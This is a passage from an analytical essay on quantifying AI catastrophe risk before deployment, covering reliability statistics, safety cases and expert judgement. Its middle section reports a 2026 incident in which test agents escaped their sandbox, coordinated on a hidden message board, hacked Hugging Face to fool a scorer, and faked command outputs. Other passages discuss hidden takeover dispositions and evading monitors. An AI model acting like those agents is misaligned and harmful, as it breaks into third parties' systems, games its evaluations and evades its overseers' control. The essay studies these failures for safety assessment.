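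$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,n+1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

The risk that the next product fails is therefore $1/(n+2)$.

| Successes so far, with no failures | Risk that the next one fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 8 | 10% |
| 18 | 5% |
| 98 | 1% |

Under Laplace's rule of succession, one earlier success is enough to meet the 50% bound in *AGI Ruin*, and 18 successes reduce the estimated risk on the next trial to 5%. The zero-failure limit required five and 59 trials without a failure for the same bounds, because it uses 95% confidence, while Laplace's rule only averages over the possible values of $p$. The estimate is less favorable for a series of deployments. After $n$ successes, the chance that the next $m$ trials all succeed is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$, so 18 successes give only a 51% chance of 18 more.

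The top row of the table is a reason for suspicion. It assigns a 50% risk to a developer who has never built anything, because an observer who knows nothing has no more reason to expect failure than success, and nobody would deploy an AGI on that basis.

The formula's estimate depends almost entirely on which earlier systems the assessor counts. If every system that did not kill a billion people counts as a success, that includes every chess program and spreadsheet ever written, and the formula gives a risk close to zero for anything that runs on a computer. Those programs could not have caused the catastrophe, so their record contains no information about a system that could. If only systems capable of killing a billion people count, there have probably been no trials, and the formula gives a risk of 50%.

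Littlewood and Strigini have a similar worry about ordinary software. They say that for most development methods there is little quantitative evidence that any product actually met its reliability requirement. They add that software engineers have often made strong claims for their methods without much evidence, so an assessor should rarely start from a prior more favourable than ignorance.

### Whether the new system belongs to the group

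A forecast from past products can go wrong because the sample is small, or because the new product differs from the old ones in some way that matters. More successes help only with the small sample. Let $w$ be the probability that the new system belongs to the same group as the earlier ones, and $r$ the risk if it does not. Then

$$P(\text{failure}) = \frac{w}{n+2} + (1-w)\,r.$$

Suppose an assessor is 70% sure that an AGI is comparable to the developer's earlier models, and thinks the risk is 90% if it is not. With eighteen successes among the earlier models, the total risk is 30.5%. With a thousand, it is 27.1%, and nearly all of that comes from the 30% chance that the earlier models were the wrong comparison. To get the total below 5%, the assessor would have to be more than 94% sure that the AGI is comparable, no matter how many successes the developer had.

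That makes $w$ the most important number in the argument, and there is no established way to work it out. Littlewood and Strigini say that assessors would need a convincing measure of how similar two software products are, covering the development processes, the finished products and the problems they solve, and that no such measure exists. They ask how similar, if at all, building an automatic landing system is to building a system that carries out the pilot's commands electronically. Both are flight software, and an engineer could have worked on both, but neither fact shows how far to trust the second because the first worked.

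AI developers can compare two models' training data, architecture and benchmark scores, and models from one company often have much in common. But two models could match on every available measure and still differ in how they would behave if they could seize control, which is the property that matters here.

Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of the same operating system varies greatly between sites, and that engineers cannot describe the difference between two environments well enough to predict reliability in one from tests in the other. A long record of good performance can also end abruptly. Telephone switches in the American Bell system reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

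### Improving a product in small steps

Gradual release is meant to solve the similarity problem by keeping each system only slightly different from the last. In conventional engineering, designers can take a working product, redesign its weakest part, and show by ordinary tests that the new part is better than the old. They then keep the improved product in service until it has a convincing record. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a series of such steps could turn a product of ordinary reliability into an extremely reliable one.

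Littlewood and Strigini also explain why relying on small steps sometimes fails. Reinforcing one part of a mechanical structure can shift the strain to another part that was not built to bear it. In some large software systems, reliability levels off after a long history of repairs, because the next repair is as likely to introduce a fault as to remove one. Relying on small steps is convincing only if the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways, such as when a safety monitor is kept as separate as possible from the main controls. They conclude that small steps are good practice but do not generally establish very high reliability.

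New AI models fit this pattern poorly. Training can change billions of parameters at once, so nobody can isolate the redesigned part and test it separately. Developers often replace a model within months, before it has much of a track record. They usually release the next version because it is more capable, and greater capability would also make a misaligned system more dangerous.

Engineers can also load a bridge with more weight than traffic will ever put on it, and then trust it under normal traffic. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no comparable stress to increase, because it fails on particular combinations of events. In a test for a hidden disposition to seize control, the closest equivalent to a heavier load would be a better opportunity to do so than any the system will have in deployment, but testers cannot safely offer one.

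### The dispute over weaker AI systems

Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list later in June 2022. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accepts that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims. He writes that researchers already have small models of alignment failures to study, and standards for understanding a model's internals that they cannot yet meet. Even deception can be studied in advance, he argues, by examining when weaker systems start to behave well only for the sake of appearances.

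Christiano also disputes that training involves a drastic jump from low to high intelligence. Developers can keep training a system as it becomes gradually more capable, so its good behaviour never has to generalise across a large gap in capability. He expects abilities to appear gradually too, because training constantly rewards impressive performance, which works against a system hiding what it can do. If so, before any system could build advanced nanotechnology, developers would have seen earlier systems do something slightly less impressive.

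He is much less optimistic that people will use what they learn. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. He also grants that above some level of capability, systems with a wide range of motives would behave well in training, because doing so preserves their influence. Good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence of a system's motives once it is capable enough, even if each step in capability was small.

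In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares restated their position and called the periods before and after the first critical try "Before" and "After". A passage from the book's online resources, reproduced in the discussion beneath Barak (2025), *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, illustrates the same problem as Yudkowsky's ten-dollar loan. In it, a colleague called Bob serves as mock dictator of a town, where people can still throw him out, before he becomes dictator of a country. Researchers could try to simulate the conditions of After in a laboratory, but to know whether the simulation puts the AI in the right state of mind, they would need a theory of how its mind works, which they could not test under the real conditions beforehand. The AI may also change as it grows more capable, or build successors whose internals differ from anything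 the researchers studied.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks the analogy leaves out most of what will happen, because there will be many Bobs and people will give them real work. One generation does an intern's job, a later one manages teams, and later ones might run a town and then a province. For the first failure to be a global catastrophe, every generation would have to hide its intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. Barak expects that a tendency to act covertly would change gradually between generations and cause visible, growing failures long before it could kill everyone. He thinks that if humanity does fail, it will be after missing many chances.

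Barak also complains that the book describes accidents in reactors and spacecraft without mentioning the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned. The book answers this by comparing AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a larger reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone. Surviving the lower rungs teaches a climber nothing about the top one. Barak replies that experience with AI so far does not suggest that the world is like this. But that experience would look much the same on Yudkowsky's ladder as on a safe one, so it cannot show which one people are climbing.

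Commenters beneath the post pressed Barak on whether success against jailbreaks and other current problems would carry over to the separate problem of a system that can win if it defects. Another commenter replied that a difference in conditions may not matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. That is true of most machines, but Littlewood and Strigini's observation about operating systems shows that software is less reliable in this respect. If a system chooses its actions according to what it can get away with, the difference between Before and After directly affects that choice. The difference matters less if the system is impatient. One commenter suggests that an AI might attempt a takeover with only a 10% chance of success because it expects stronger rivals later, which would give people a warning.

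Other critics focus on Yudkowsky's confidence. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls an AI takeover plausible but argues that his case for putting the probability above 98% fails. Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Both criticisms are fair, but a developer who wants to deploy has to show that the probability is below 50%, and rejecting 98% does not show that.

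The disagreement is about how often a dangerous line of systems would fail visibly while people could still survive the failures. The more often it would, the stronger the evidence of safety from a clean record, as with a clean test result.

### The Hugging Face breach

The record has not been clean since July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden code. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces their behaviour to the training of such models in May.

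On 12 May, an agent in training left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to the isolated machines. On 26 May, an agent used the same service to reach the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later led the security response did not know how significant it was. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents caused an Artifactory outage. Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also happened to wipe the agents' message board. The company then resumed its tests. OpenAI's timeline dates both the rebuilt service and a new message board to 8 July.

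Two days later, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that their owners had accidentally exposed online. On 11 July, agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by the next day they had administrator access to several groups of machines. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, after agents had also attacked its internal network, and the company connected the two events the next day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and heard they had already been revoked.

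Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack.

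Within four hours, the agents had found a general way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to believe that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. Most of the agents that gave a reason for attacking Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the days of hacking did not raise their scores.

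OpenAI lists four patterns of misaligned behaviour behind the incident: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. One agent recognised that it had no permission to harm real infrastructure and paused, but carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others read the board, judged the hacking unethical and left.

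Both unauthorised messaging and attempts to probe the test infrastructure became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the run rewarded some of the probing. OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses for customers. In its later tests, adding the standard ChatGPT instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports the company's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that models were escaping their test environments.

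OpenAI was not the only company with such problems, since incidents in cybersecurity tests also contributed to Anthropic's higher risk rating.

### What the breach is evidence of

Nobody died in the breach, but it would be misleading for a developer to claim a perfect record on catastrophes on that basis. If failure means breaking into a third party's computers without permission, the record now includes one failure. With $f$ failures in $n$ trials, the earlier formula gives a risk of $(f+1)/(n+2)$, so one failure after 18 successes raises the estimated risk for the next system from 5% to 9.5%. This estimate is for another breach, and the formula can't convert it into a risk of catastrophe.

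Unlike safe tests, the breach also provides a record of what agents did with a real opportunity. The servers and credentials were real, and more than half of the agents on the message board joined the attack. The 700 failures were not independent, because the agents shared a model and a single agent's post could change what hundreds of others did. An assessor who had tested agents one at a time and multiplied their failure rates would have missed this dependence.

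The breach fits Barak's prediction of visible failures that grow in size. It does less to refute Yudkowsky, who expects deception from systems that can reason well about when to strike, whereas these agents announced their plans on a shared board and wrote down their doubts. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although more than 7% of the transcripts he and his colleagues studied contained false command outputs that agents had produced while looking for ways to fool the scorer. Systems that wanted to deceive investigators could use the same technique. The events most strongly support Christiano's worry about institutions, since the evidence was available in May and the company kept going.

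Developers can at least correct the failures they see. OpenAI has isolated its test machines better and now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in training and tests where its strongest models can use tools. It is also training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions. It says that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using knowledge of this incident, so the claim is stronger evidence that they would catch a repeat of the July incident than that they would catch a new kind of failure. The first repair, in early July, removed the message board without changing whatever had led agents to build it, and they soon built another.

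Repeated repair also brings diminishing returns, as Butler and Finelli's experiment showed. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control program whose testers fixed a fault after each failure. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the program's estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 units to 1,054, while its total running time grew nearly twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A developer who fixes the cause of every incident will therefore remove the most frequent problems first and may never encounter a rare one that could cause a catastrophe.

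### Turning near misses into a risk estimate

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run its Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979 to learn from accidents that almost happened. When something goes wrong at a reactor, analysts take a model of the ways the plant could suffer core damage. They set the probability of the failures that occurred to 1, leave the remaining safeguards at their usual failure rates, and calculate how likely core damage was given those failures. An event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

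Suppose a reactor loses its outside power supply and one of its two emergency generators does not start. The second generator starts, and the core is not damaged. If the second generator fails once in 50 attempts, and the last line of defence fails once in 20 when both generators are out, the event had a one-in-1,000 chance of ending in core damage.

Analysts can then add up these probabilities across many reactors. If a fleet of 100 reactors has precursors in one year that add up to 0.002, the estimated rate of core damage is 0.002 divided by 100, or one in 50,000 per reactor per year. For the same 100 reactor-years without core damage, the zero-failure limit is about 3% per year. The estimate from near misses can be much lower because it also uses what engineers know about the safeguards that held. It depends on that knowledge being accurate, and it leaves out any route to core damage missing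 from the model.

For the Hugging Face breach, an analyst would assign a probability of 1 to the escape from the test environment and to the intrusion, because both happened. The analyst would then estimate how likely the agents were to gain lasting control before anyone stopped them, and how likely they would then have been to do something that killed a billion people. Guesses of one in 100 and one in 1,000 might be used, which multiply to one in 100,000. Unlike the failure rate of a diesel generator, these guesses would not come from repeated trials.

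The estimate would also go out of date quickly, because an AI developer's models, unlike a reactor, become more powerful between one incident and the next. If the chance that such an incident ends in catastrophe doubled with each generation, one in 100,000 would grow to about one in 6,000 after four generations. If it rose tenfold each time, it would reach 10%, and nobody has a long enough record to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

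To do better, analysts would need several things that nuclear regulators already have in some form:

- Developers would have to report every serious incident, along with how many agents were running and for how long. Without that exposure, three incidents in a year could mean a dangerous model or a very large number of tests.
- They would need a map of the routes from misbehaviour to catastrophe, with the safeguards on each route.
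- Each safeguard would need a failure rate measured against agents that try to defeat it. Some caution about software safeguards would also be sensible. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.
- Investigators would have to find the cause of each incident and check that the repair removes it.

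METR has asked for investigations that would supply part of this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what they should establish, including which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded, whether training had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. An analyst has to answer that last question to estimate how close an incident came to catastrophe. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months. The July investigation was narrower because its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs.

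Even with all of this, the method would cover only failures that leave traces. A system that causes no incidents because it is waiting until it can win would add nothing to the estimate.

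## Combining the evidence and deciding whether to deploy

Tests, proofs, theories and track records have different weaknesses, so an assessor can sometimes use one to make up for the weaknesses of another. For example, the record of past incidents may reveal a kind of failure that a proof's specification left out. Engineers in dangerous industries combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Makers of cars and military aircraft now use it too.

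The engineers divide a claim about the whole system into smaller claims, and keep dividing until evidence can support each one directly. For the sample deployment of a thousand copies over two years, a very simple case might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Claim | Main evidence | Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system has no hidden disposition to cause a catastrophe | Tests and blind audits | 15% | 10% |
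| Ordinary slips will not cause one | Estimates of rare failures, incidents with earlier models | 2% | 3% |
| The system cannot act outside the channels its operators open | Proofs, and attacks on the container | 1% | 2% |
| These claims cover every route to catastrophe | Review by outside critics | – | 5% |

The third column gives the probability of a catastrophe by that route if the argument is sound. The fourth gives the probability that the argument is unsound, perhaps because a premise is false. The last row allows for routes that nobody has thought of.

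### Combining the risk and the doubt

British regulators faced a smaller version of this problem in the early 1990s, when they had to decide whether to license the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The software that would shut the reactor down in an emergency was allowed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts disagreed about whether the evidence supported this figure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* that some people seemed to reason that, because they were reasonably confident of one in 10,000, they could claim only one in 1,000 and treat that as certain.

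Bishop and colleagues worked out when such a step is justified. Suppose an expert has confidence $1-x$ that the probability of failure is at most $y$, and will not say anything more. The most pessimistic beliefs that fit this statement put the probability of failure at exactly $y$ if the claim is true, and at 1 if it is false. The overall probability of failure is therefore at most

$$(1-x)\,y + x = x + y - xy.$$

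An assessor who is 96% confident that a deployment carries a risk of at most 1% has $x = 0.04$ and $y = 0.01$. The overall probability of catastrophe is then at most 4.96%, just below Yudkowsky's stricter figure. If the assessor is instead 60% confident that the risk is at most 10%, the overall probability is at most 46%. That meets the 50% bound, even though the assessor sees a 40% chance that the claim is false.

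The rule is easier to apply when stated in terms of avoiding a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding one is at least $(1-x)(1-y)$, the assessor's confidence in the claim multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe if the claim is true.

| Confidence in the claim | Highest risk the claim may allow for a 50% total | For a 5% total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | impossible |
| 60% | 16.7% | impossible |
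| 80% | 37.5% | impossible |
| 96% | 47.9% | 1.04% |
| 99% | 49.5% | 4.04% |

The total can never be lower than the doubt $x$. Someone who is only 90% confident in an argument cannot use it to justify a 5% bound, even if the argument concludes that the risk is zero.

This makes the rule very demanding for reactors. To support a failure probability of one in 1,000 with doubt included, an expert would need 99.91% confidence in a claim of one in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues consider the rule too conservative to be useful until the system has some record of successful operation. The failure probability then falls quickly. An expert who is 99% confident that software fails on less than 0.05% of demands starts with a total of about 1.05%, but 50 demands without a failure reduce it to 0.057%, because software that was certain to fail would have failed on the first demand. A first AGI deployment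 has no such record, but the rule is still usable there because a 50% bound leaves room for a great deal of doubt.

The formula's pessimism is also more realistic for an AGI than for a reactor. A reactor's software probably still works most of the time even if a claim about it is false, whereas catastrophe may be close to certain if the claim that an AGI has no hidden disposition is false. An assessor who can defend a lower probability of catastrophe in that case, $r$, may replace $x$ with $xr$ in the left-hand side of the formula. If $r$ is 90%, the total in the 46% example falls only to 42%.

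In the four-part case above, the risks add up to 18%. The chance that at least one argument is unsound is at most the sum of the doubts, which is 20%. The rule then gives a total of 34.4%, which would meet the 50% bound but is nearly seven times the 5% bound.

Bishop and colleagues warn against applying the total separately to each demand in a series. Suppose developers plan ten deployments, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe if the same argument is sound, and the assessor has a 4% doubt about that argument. If an unsound argument is assumed to make catastrophe certain, the total for one deployment is 4.96%. All ten deployments depend on the same argument, so the doubt should be counted only once, which limits the chance of at least one catastrophe to about 13%. Applying 4.96% to each deployment independently would count the doubt ten times and give about 40%.

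### Arguments that fail together

Small doubts about each part of a long argument add up quickly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a safety case about criminals using AI for cyberattacks. That part claims that if a model makes a new type of attack possible, the developer will notice and take the model offline within seven days. Monitors must detect the attack within one day, staff must revise the safety case within the next five, and the company must switch the model off within one more. Counting its supporting premises, the argument has seven parts.

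To be 95% confident in the seven-day claim, an assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each part. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult, since new attacks can go undetected for weeks and managers may be under pressure to keep a model online. They gave the parts illustrative confidences of between 60% and 90%, which multiply to about 17% for the whole claim. Adding up the doubts about each part instead gave 150%, which is too high to guarantee any confidence in the claim.

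Multiplication is exact only if the parts are independent. Barrett and colleagues point out that monitoring, revision and shutdown are not, because they may rely on the same budget, staff and research. If a strong team makes every part more likely to hold, the probability that all of them hold is higher than the product, so multiplication is not overconfident. Adding up the doubts about each part never understates the total doubt, however the parts are related.

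Dependence is a much bigger problem when a developer offers two arguments for the same claim, either of which is supposed to be enough. Suppose the developer in the four-part case adds a second argument that the system has no hidden disposition, based on inspecting its internals. Each argument has a 10% chance of being unsound. If their failures were independent, both would fail only 1% of the time. But suppose both assume that training has not taught the system to evade inspection, and there is an 8% chance that this is false. Both arguments then fail at least 8% of the time, and adding the second reduces the total probability of catastrophe from 34.4% to about 33%, instead of to the 28% expected if failures were independent.

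A reviewer can look for shared premises by listing the premises of each argument and noting which appear more than once. Red-teaming, replayed conversations and blind audits may all depend on the system not recognising that it is being tested. A containment proof does not depend on this, so it adds more to a set of tests than another kind of test would.

The arithmetic also gives developers a reason to leave things out. Deleting the last row of the four-part case would lower the total from 34.4% to about 30% without making anything safer. Barrett and colleagues also note that thorough cases tend to score lower because they contain more claims. The usual remedy is to adjust the result by hand, which makes it more subjective. Barrett and colleagues still recommend assessing confidence, because finding and ranking doubts improves the case even when the final number is unreliable. They also want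 critics from outside the company to search for flaws.

### What AI developers do now

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without enough of the engineering behind it. They say AI developers usually argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because they could not find a problem with it. Aircraft engineers point to the decisions that made a plane safe, from the first design onwards, and use tests as only one part of the argument. Without that history, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision somebody has already made.

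This criticism is especially strong for an AGI, because tests that find no failures may provide very little evidence about a hidden disposition. Evidence about what training rewarded would add information that final tests cannot provide. But safety engineers also expect to revise a safety case after deployment as they learn from incidents, and those revisions are of little use if the first serious incident is the catastrophe.

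Feakins and colleagues sketch a better argument, with controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Its top-level goal is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", with no probability attached. They propose that developers reduce each remaining risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a British standard under which a company may stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This is a sensible rule for deciding how hard to work on safety, but it cannot replace a bound, because the lowest risk of catastrophe that anyone can practicably reach could still be 60%.

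OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a run of reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training with rewards) on its most advanced models. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI describes this as "an aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Its guidelines include tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress, and keeping records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment.

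OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company relies on several layers of protection so that others can help if one fails, which works best if the layers have different weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that good monitoring depends on how much a model's reasoning and actions reveal, so a model that learned to hide its intentions could both pass the alignment tests and evade the monitors.

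OpenAI's standard for deployment is a matter of judgement. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a highly capable model until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal group of leaders advises top management, which can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for European law, warns that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so a reviewer would have to check which definition a claim uses.

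Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in words, most recently as "low". Neither "low" nor "sufficiently minimized" is a probability of catastrophe or comes with a numerical confidence. If "low" meant at most 2% and an assessor was 90% confident in the reasoning behind it, the rule would give a total of 11.8%. If it meant at most 0.1%, the total with the same confidence would be 10.1%, so the missing confidence matters more here than the exact meaning of the word.

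Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that companies still do much of the testing themselves. OpenAI's four outside evaluators can also access training data and staff. One of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These arrangements could give outsiders some of the development evidence that Feakins and colleagues want.

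### Expert judgement as evidence

Most of the numbers in an AGI safety case would be expert judgements, including nearly all those in the doubts column. Bishop and colleagues observe that experts find it hard to state even one or two such confidence levels, and are very poor at estimating extremely small probabilities. The second problem is slightly less serious for an AGI assessor, because 5% is not an extremely small probability.

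An expert's approval is evidence of safety only to the extent that the expert would have rejected an unsafe system. Suppose a reviewer would approve 90% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones. By the same calculation as for a test, approval lowers an assessor's probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to 40%. Ten independent approvals would lower it to 1.7%. But if all ten reviewers relied on the same test report and would have made the same judgement from it, their approvals would count as one, and the probability would stay at 40%.

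Reviewers' interests matter for the same reason. Someone whose employer wants to deploy may be quicker to approve an unsafe system, so their approval is weaker evidence than a disinterested reviewer's, while an objection from them is stronger evidence. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic fear their most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely. Some reportedly want to restrict access, and others question whether to continue training stronger models. The report relies on unnamed sources and gives no probabilities, but these employees have seen the models and have little to gain from stopping.

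Barrett and colleagues tried to make expert estimates easier to reproduce by having language models play the experts. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which panelists give estimates, consider one another's reasons and revise. Other people can rerun the panel and read its reasoning. However, models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and if the AGI had learned to misrepresent something, a panel of related models would misrepresent it too.

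A more basic objection is that nobody has a validated way to produce these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider how a forecaster might justify an estimate to a sceptic. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but there is no comparable group for human extinction caused by AI. The comparisons people have suggested, which include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths, don't show whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Scientists can calculate the risk from asteroids using a theory of a purely physical system, but there is no such theory for AI. That leaves subjective estimates, which may be no more than guesses. People tend to trust them anyway, because most other published probabilities come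 from a tested method.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use the estimates to make policy. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They do not object to forecasting in general, or to companies using forecasts of AI risk privately. Narayanan advises a project that regularly surveys experts about the future of AI, and considers it extremely valuable. He and Kapoor reposted their essay in 2026 because they think newer estimates are no more rigorous than the earlier ones.

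The objection that the method is unvalidated is correct, but it applies equally to low estimates. A developer who puts the risk of its own deployment at 5% has no better reference class or theory than a critic who puts it at 80%. The objection therefore doesn't support a claim that the bound holds.

There is still a good case for using forecasts. Anyone who deploys an AGI is treating the risk as acceptable whether or not they give a number, and a number lets other people check the reasoning. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge that some engineers they respect consider such figures a "dangerous temptation for self-delusion". They reply that the uncertainty exists anyway, and that probability lets people compare different sources of doubt. They also consider it useful to know when the calculation shows little reason for confidence in a system.

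Assessors can also test the forecasters. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they rate at 20% happen about 20% of the time. Before a deployment, experts could predict whether auditors will find a flaw in the next model, or whether a monitor will miss a staged attack. Someone who does badly on many such questions should have little influence on the final estimate. A good record is weaker evidence, because skill at predicting small, frequent events may not carry over to a catastrophe that has never happened. Calibrated forecasts are therefore best used for the parts of a safety case that can be checked, and assessors should remain very uncertain about the rest.

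### When the bound has not been shown

In their 1993 paper on this situation, Littlewood and Strigini found that combining different kinds of evidence supported stronger claims than any one kind alone, but that these claims still often fell short of real requirements by several factors of ten. In 2011 they thought this conclusion still held. Faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment was trustworthy. They criticised aviation authorities for requiring a very low probability of failure and then, because nobody could demonstrate it, certifying aircraft by an insufficient method. An AGI developer could do the same by announcing a 5% bound and then deploying after routine evaluations that do not establish it.

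The developer can instead decide not to deploy. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A company that does this gives up revenue and whatever good the system would have done, and rivals may continue.

Another option is to deploy a less powerful system. At Sizewell B, regulators relaxed the software's reliability requirement from one failure in 10,000 demands to one in 1,000, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut down the reactor. Later tests supported the weaker figure. An AGI developer could require less of the AGI by removing tools, running fewer copies or having people carry out the dangerous steps. If Yudkowsky is right that no weak system can complete a pivotal task, the safer version will not remove the danger from rivals, though it may still be worth deploying for other purposes.

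Developers can also postpone the decision until they obtain specified evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it did smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A delay is most useful if the developer announces beforehand which results would allow the work to continue and how likely an unsafe system would be to produce them. Otherwise, the developer can keep testing until something looks good enough. The new evidence should also address the largest part of the risk. In the four-part case, removing all the risk and doubt about ordinary slips would lower the total from 34.4% to about 30%, while halving the risk and doubt about a hidden disposition would lower it to about 24%.

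The remaining choice is to accept the risk openly. Littlewood and Strigini allow that people could set a less strict requirement, at least when a system first goes into operation, but they want everyone to treat this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. Engineers should not stretch the evidence to make the decision look technical. For an AGI, this would mean publishing the estimated probability of catastrophe, the doubts about that estimate and the reasons for going ahead, and letting a publicly accountable body decide.

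No such body clearly has that job currently. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, finds that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, but the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. OpenAI has called for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, but for now its managers can overrule its safety advisers.

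### The burden of proof and the risk of waiting

Industries that use safety cases generally expect the company that creates a hazard to show that it is acceptably safe. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on governments that want to restrict AI, arguing that restrictions have definite downsides while the danger is speculative. That position is reasonable for the release of an ordinary model, but much less convincing for a deployment meant to change the course of history. A developer who claims that a system can carry out a pivotal task is also claiming that it is powerful enough to be dangerous, and the people who might die have not agreed to the risk. The developer also controls most of the evidence. If it cannot show that the bound holds, critics' inability to show otherwise is no reason to deploy.

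The strongest argument for deploying without proof is that waiting is dangerous too. Let $D$ be the probability that the deployment causes a catastrophe, $R$ the probability that a rival's AGI eventually will if nobody stops it, and $s$ the probability that a deployment which avoids catastrophe succeeds in stopping the rivals. If the developer deploys, the total probability of catastrophe is

$$D + (1-D)(1-s)R.$$

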